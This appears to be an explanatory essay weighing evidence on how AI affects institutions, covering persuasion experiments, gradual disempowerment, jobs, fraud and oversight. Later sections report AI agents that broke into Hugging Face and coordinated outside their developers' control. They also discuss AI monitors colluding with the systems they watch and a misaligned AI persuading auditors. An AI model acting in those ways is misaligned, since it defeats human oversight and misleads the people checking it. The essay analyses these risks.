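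One argument is that AI will erode institutions' expertise. Once an AI system seems good enough, managers who need to save money will replace people with it. New staff will then have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from, and those who remain will get less practice. Staff will become less skilled even when the system is right, and someone will still have to find and fix its errors.

Hartzog and Silbey's next premise is that software hides the rules. A patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a bill may learn only that the treatment now costs more, not whether there was a good reason. Automation also removes people who might refuse to go along. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 did not pass on a computer's false warning of an American missile attack.

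They also argue that AI isolates people, who lose the habit of working through disagreements with colleagues. They cite a survey about "workslop", careless AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 42% thought the sender less trustworthy than before and 37% less intelligent.

The final premise is that safeguards will fail because people under pressure take shortcuts. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

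The evidence supports some of these premises better than others. The Dutch case shows that automated suspicion can do serious harm, while the workslop survey shows only that colleagues annoy each other. The claim about shortcuts is too strong, since hospitals do get busy nurses to have a colleague check the dose of a dangerous drug. Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI rarely produces truly original ideas, which institutions need in order to adapt. That looks less convincing now that an OpenAI model has disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, an example that Boaz Barak gives in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

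Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarizes a response from Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. He says that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with ideal institutions, whereas real courts and universities often fall short. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Some of the extra filings in the tribunal's queue would come from people in this position, and some of their claims would be valid.

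Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for the legal website Jotwell, sees a disagreement about how to handle risk. Perlman would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use separately. Hartzog and Silbey treat the possible loss as so large and hard to reverse that precaution should come first. Their position makes most sense for changes that would be hard to undo, such as letting a court's last experienced clerks leave. It makes less sense for a trial of software that sorts incoming letters, which is easy to end.

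### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from single institutions to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
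2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may produce those results more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
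6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to direct resources, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

To see how the third step could work, suppose a country's yearly income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40, and the government taxes both at 30%. It gets 60% of its revenue from wages, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and educated. AI then triples the country's income to 300, but workers receive only 10. The government's revenue rises from 30 to 90, and just 3 of that comes from wages. It could now afford to treat its citizens far better, but it would lose very little revenue if it neglected them.

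Citizens could still vote for a share of the new wealth. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder, because companies and states could use AI to shape public opinion.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, objects that the argument does not show that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the people who own them. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. A small group of people is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. The author guesses that total disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers have solved alignment. Because the process would be gradual, people could also learn from its early stages and respond.

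A defender of the hypothesis can reply that formal ownership does not guarantee control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But earlier kings resisted losing this power. Charles I was executed and James II fled the country, so the comparison suggests open conflict more than gradual drift. For a citizen who owns no capital, it may also make little difference whether a few billionaires or no humans at all are in charge.

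Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection from sociology. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that limits it. In their account, society moves towards disaster with little opposition, whereas past changes of this size have led people to organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect pressure from one system to weaken resistance in another.

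All of this is still a forecast. Wages remain the main source of income for most households, so nobody has yet observed how a government behaves when it no longer needs its citizens' work.

### Persuasion that works, then fades

The evidence is much better on whether AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June and later revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. They planned their analysis in advance and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

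In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, these chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for AI |
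|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said, but they still lost by about 4 points.

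AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and were hardly more likely to think a persuader dishonest if the persuader made more of them.

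In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, which for the opinion experiments was five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded in these experiments, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

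A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. It could still matter in the week before a vote or during a public consultation, when the effect has had little time to fade. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and many voters would end the chat long before 14 minutes.

The experiments did not measure trust in institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen campaigns that are already rich, or the companies that decide what their models argue for, but could also help small charities compete. An agency that has to answer thousands of false but plausible claims has a more immediate problem, because checking a claim takes longer than making one.

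### Jobs, fraud and public confidence

People who lose work to AI may lose trust in the governments that let it happen. The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records from the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for firm-wide changes. There was no such fall among older workers in the exposed jobs.

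Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard got a different result in Denmark, also in 2025. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%.

Both findings could be right. A firm that stops hiring beginners does not change the pay of the people it already employs, so a study of average earnings could miss the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. But the American decline may have other causes, such as higher interest rates or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Both studies also use data from before the AI agents of 2026.

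The harm fraud does to its victims is easier to measure. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. It is much harder to measure how far such cases make people doubt genuine calls and recordings.

AI cannot be the main reason for low trust in the US government. In 1964, 77% of Americans trusted it to do what is right most of the time, according to the Pew Research Center. Only about 20% did in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Horwitz makes a similar point about institutions in general, comparing AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. If he is right, slower AI progress would prevent some further damage but would not restore the trust institutions had already lost.

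### How fast institutions have responded

The case for slowing down assumes that institutions would use the extra time. Recent responses to AI have taken anything from weeks to years.

| Response | Problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| NIH limit on grant applications | Too many machine-written applications | About ten weeks from announcement to effect |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes | Eleven months from first bill to law, then a year for platforms to prepare |
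| Proposed US court rule on machine-generated evidence | Evidence that may be unreliable | More than two years from publication to effect, on the usual timetable |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | AI in decisions such as hiring and benefits | More than six years from proposal to effect, under a delay proposed in 2025 |

The NIH could act quickly because it already had the power to set the terms of its grants. The Take It Down Act dealt with a narrow harm that had obvious victims and few defenders. The European rules cover many industries, and companies had reason to resist the cost of compliance. The technical standards companies needed were also late.

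An extra year would therefore help some institutions much more than others. The NIH could change its rules several times in a year, but the European rules need more than six years. Barak similarly contrasts COVID-19, which governments responded to within weeks, with climate change, which they have argued about for decades. He suspects that some risks from AI are more like climate change, because they build up slowly and people disagree about them. A slowdown would do little about these risks unless politicians also had a reason to act sooner.

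Speed can also make a response worse. The NIH limit is simple, but it treats a productive scientist the same as someone who submits 40 machine-written proposals. A court that turned people away after their sixth case would deny some of them their rights. Courts need slower solutions, such as more clerks or penalties for lawyers who do not check their references.

Courts may already have some of the powers they need. In June 2025 the English High Court warned that, under existing law, lawyers who cite invented cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

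### Whether AI can strengthen institutions

Supporters of acceleration can argue that better AI would give institutions the capacity they lack. Early results are promising for some tasks, but few come from careful trials.

In an experiment published in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that about 30 US federal judges had already decided. The judges tended to favour a more sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o mostly followed precedent, even when instructed to behave more like a human judge. A defendant might prefer the model's consistency, but courts sometimes need a judge who sees that a rule does not fit the case.

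Courts have used AI mainly for support. The higher regional court in Stuttgart, Germany, used an assistant to sort thousands of similar lawsuits about diesel cars. IBM, which developed the assistant with the court, says it cut processing time by more than half. That is the supplier's estimate, not the result of an independent trial. Still, sorting similar cases is the kind of help an overloaded court needs.

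Evidence from government offices is less consistent. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no firm evidence that time savings made staff more productive. People may overestimate the time they save, or spend it checking the AI's work.

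The British government said in 2025 that it had recovered a record £480 million from fraud and error in a year, partly by using AI. That total does not show how much was recovered through AI and how much through investigators and older ways of comparing records. After the Dutch scandal, a government would also want to know how many honest people it had accused by using such a system.

Barak is more interested in checks on those in power than in office work. He worries that governments will use AI for things that human officials might refuse to do. An official told to harass the government's opponents might resign or tell a journalist, but an AI agent probably would not. He also notes that legislatures and courts have been slower to adopt AI than the executive they are supposed to check.

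Barak proposes giving oversight bodies, the press and the public strong AI models of their own. An AI monitor could read every document in an agency, so officials could not hide misconduct by overwhelming investigators with documents. The operators could erase its memory afterwards, which might make it safe to show it secrets that human inspectors are not allowed to see. Barak wants the monitor to follow clear rules and elected bodies to decide what it may report, rather than letting the AI decide for itself when to leak secrets.

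This would restore some accountability, provided that the people under investigation do not write the monitor's instructions and the monitor does not collude with the systems it watches. Barak thinks current models rarely collude, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate. Those agents were working on similar tasks, whereas a monitor would have instructions to catch the other system, so the case is a reason for concern but does not disprove Barak's view.

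Human auditors can also be a weak point. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI could use its persuasive skill on them. Auditors might reduce this risk by examining records and test results before reading the AI's explanation of them.

Faster progress would give stronger tools both to oversight bodies and to the agencies they supervise. Oversight improves only if the oversight bodies get access to these tools at about the same time as the agencies. Parliaments and courts could arrange that with existing models, without waiting for better ones.

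### When several moderate shocks combine

Barak thinks that if the transition to advanced AI goes badly, the most likely cause will be several smaller problems that make each other worse, rather than a single disaster. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which became far larger than any of the countries involved had intended.

He roughly outlines how this could happen. People blame AI for job losses and turn against it, so companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and AI companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and keeps new models from the public, so only AI companies and security agencies can use them. Rumours spread about what these secret models can do, especially after one or two act outside their developers'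 control. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and attacks.

The evidence is strongest for the early links.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Job losses turn people against AI | Some young Americans have lost ground in exposed jobs, but the cause is uncertain |
| Scarce computing power goes to the richest customers | Memory suppliers already favour large data centres, though because of high demand and not a backlash |
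| Attackers use AI to do moderate damage | Attackers used AI agents against Swiss infrastructure in 2026, without causing major outages |
| The government keeps new models from the public | Attacks have led to hasty laws before, but none of this kind |
| A model acts outside its developer's control | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| China moves to a secret programme | Forecast only |
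| One side attacks first | Forecast only |

An attack or a shortage can also lead to decisions that make the next danger worse. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the spring of 2020, when masks and medical equipment were scarce, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports. Each was trying to protect its own hospitals, but together they made supplies harder to get for countries that could not produce their own.

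A ban on public access to new AI models could have a similar effect. Water companies and hospitals would lose access to the best tools for finding flaws in their own networks, while attackers could keep using open models they had already downloaded. The next attack might then do more damage and increase pressure for a wider ban. Outside researchers would also find it harder to notice if the secret models were misbehaving.

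Any one detailed story like this is unlikely to come true. If each of its seven steps had even odds, the whole chain would have less than a 1% chance of happening, the same as the seven-step plan for a biological attack. But many other chains of events could also end badly. If there were twenty, independent and equally likely, the chance of at least one happening would be about one in seven. These numbers are invented, so they show only that an improbable example does not make the general worry improbable.

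Jedlička's criticism of gradual disempowerment applies differently to Barak's scenario, in which there is plenty of public resistance and it causes some of the damage. Jedlička warns that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of very powerful AI, and not only from the technology. He compares this to a run on a healthy bank, which fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a country might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to build a superintelligence.

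Governments can prepare for some of these decisions. Barak expects better policies on job losses if politicians work them out in advance instead of in response to a backlash, and the same is true of emergency limits on AI. A legislature could decide now which models a government may withdraw after an attack, how long the withdrawal may last, and which hospitals and water companies would keep access. It could also require a public review before anyone extends the withdrawal.
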